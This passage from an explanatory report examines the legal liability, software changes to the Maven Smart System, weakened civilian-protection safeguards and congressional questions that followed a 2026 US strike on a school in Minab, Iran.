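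Orenstein wrote in March that this kind of liability was unlikely without evidence that commanders had received a specific warning about the misclassification. CNN's later report provides some evidence of warnings, but they concerned the age of the intelligence, so they probably do not meet that standard. They matter more for dereliction of duty under US military law, which Orenstein considers the realistic basis for a prosecution. That offence requires only that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and wilfully or negligently failed to perform it. Orenstein had in mind whoever failed to update the data, but a commander who set aside a warning for the sake of speed might now face the same charge.

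The UN mission reached a harsher conclusion by considering a different crime. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had launched an "indiscriminate attack", which is different from deliberately targeting a school, so Orenstein's point about intent does not directly answer the finding. A criminal conviction would require a higher standard of proof than "reasonable grounds". Human Rights Watch also argued in March that the attack violated the laws of war and was not just a "blameless mistake", even if nobody had meant to hit a school.

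The later missiles raise a further legal issue, because if officers could have seen the result of the first strike, they had a duty to reconsider before sending more. Orenstein describes three strikes and says that parents heard from the school after the first that children had survived and were sheltering inside. But the father who spoke to the Post remembered the next two blasts coming only five or ten seconds after the first, which would have left no time to reconsider. The Associated Press could not establish how many munitions hit the school. Only the military's records can show whether officers planned the missiles as a single salvo.

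### What Central Command changed

Since the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Central Command staff also use more public information and have stricter procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

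These changes address weaknesses, especially if refreshing a target means looking at the building again and not just renewing the date on its file. But Maven still cannot correct the authoritative database. If Maven flags a school and an analyst removes the building from one strike list, the old label may remain in the DIA's records for the next planner to find. An analyst's 2019 discovery was lost in much the same way. Central Command has not published any test of how many outdated targets the new checks catch.

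Another safeguard weakened when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, after taking office, cut the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, an office created at the direction of Congress in 2022. Wes Bryant, who worked there, told the Associated Press that the cuts stopped its work updating the no-strike lists, which people at the Pentagon knew were out of date. A former official called the bombing a natural result of such changes. That is plausible but unproven, because the Minab record had been wrong for years before the cuts and nobody can say whether the office would have reviewed it in time.

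The military may also be limiting what it can learn from the strike. Cohen's sources said that analysts completed the first two stages of damage assessment within a week, but that by early July nobody had ordered the third, in which DIA analysts normally review all available intelligence. The sources also said that Central Command had restricted the investigation's interviews to a handful of officers, even though commanders still launching strikes could have used the information to avoid similar mistakes. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage and that the two could not run at the same time. That may explain why the DIA did not conduct its own review, but not why so few officers could see the interviews.

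### What Congress wants to know

In March, more than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Hegseth about the use of AI in the Iran strikes and whether the Pentagon would investigate Minab as a possible war crime. In July, about two dozen Democratic senators demanded an unclassified account of what had happened and what the department was doing to keep it from happening again (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, Reuters, 2026). Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told the Associated Press that Congress had not received enough information and that the issue "has not gone away".

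In June, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, proposed requiring the Pentagon to report to Congress on its use of AI in strikes on Iran between 28 February and 10 June (Ansari, 2026, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*). The report would describe where the software fitted into the process, how accurate it was, what technical errors it made, and whether it took any tactical decision without real-time human involvement. The amendment's adoption is unconfirmed.

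The Pentagon could answer most of those questions reassuringly without explaining the Minab strike. If Maven only displayed a wrong label that people had left in the database, the Pentagon could truthfully report that the software had no fault and that a human approved every strike. To find out why the school was still on the list, Congress would also have to ask how old the record behind each target was, which warnings commanders bypassed, and what evidence each reviewer opened before approving the strike.
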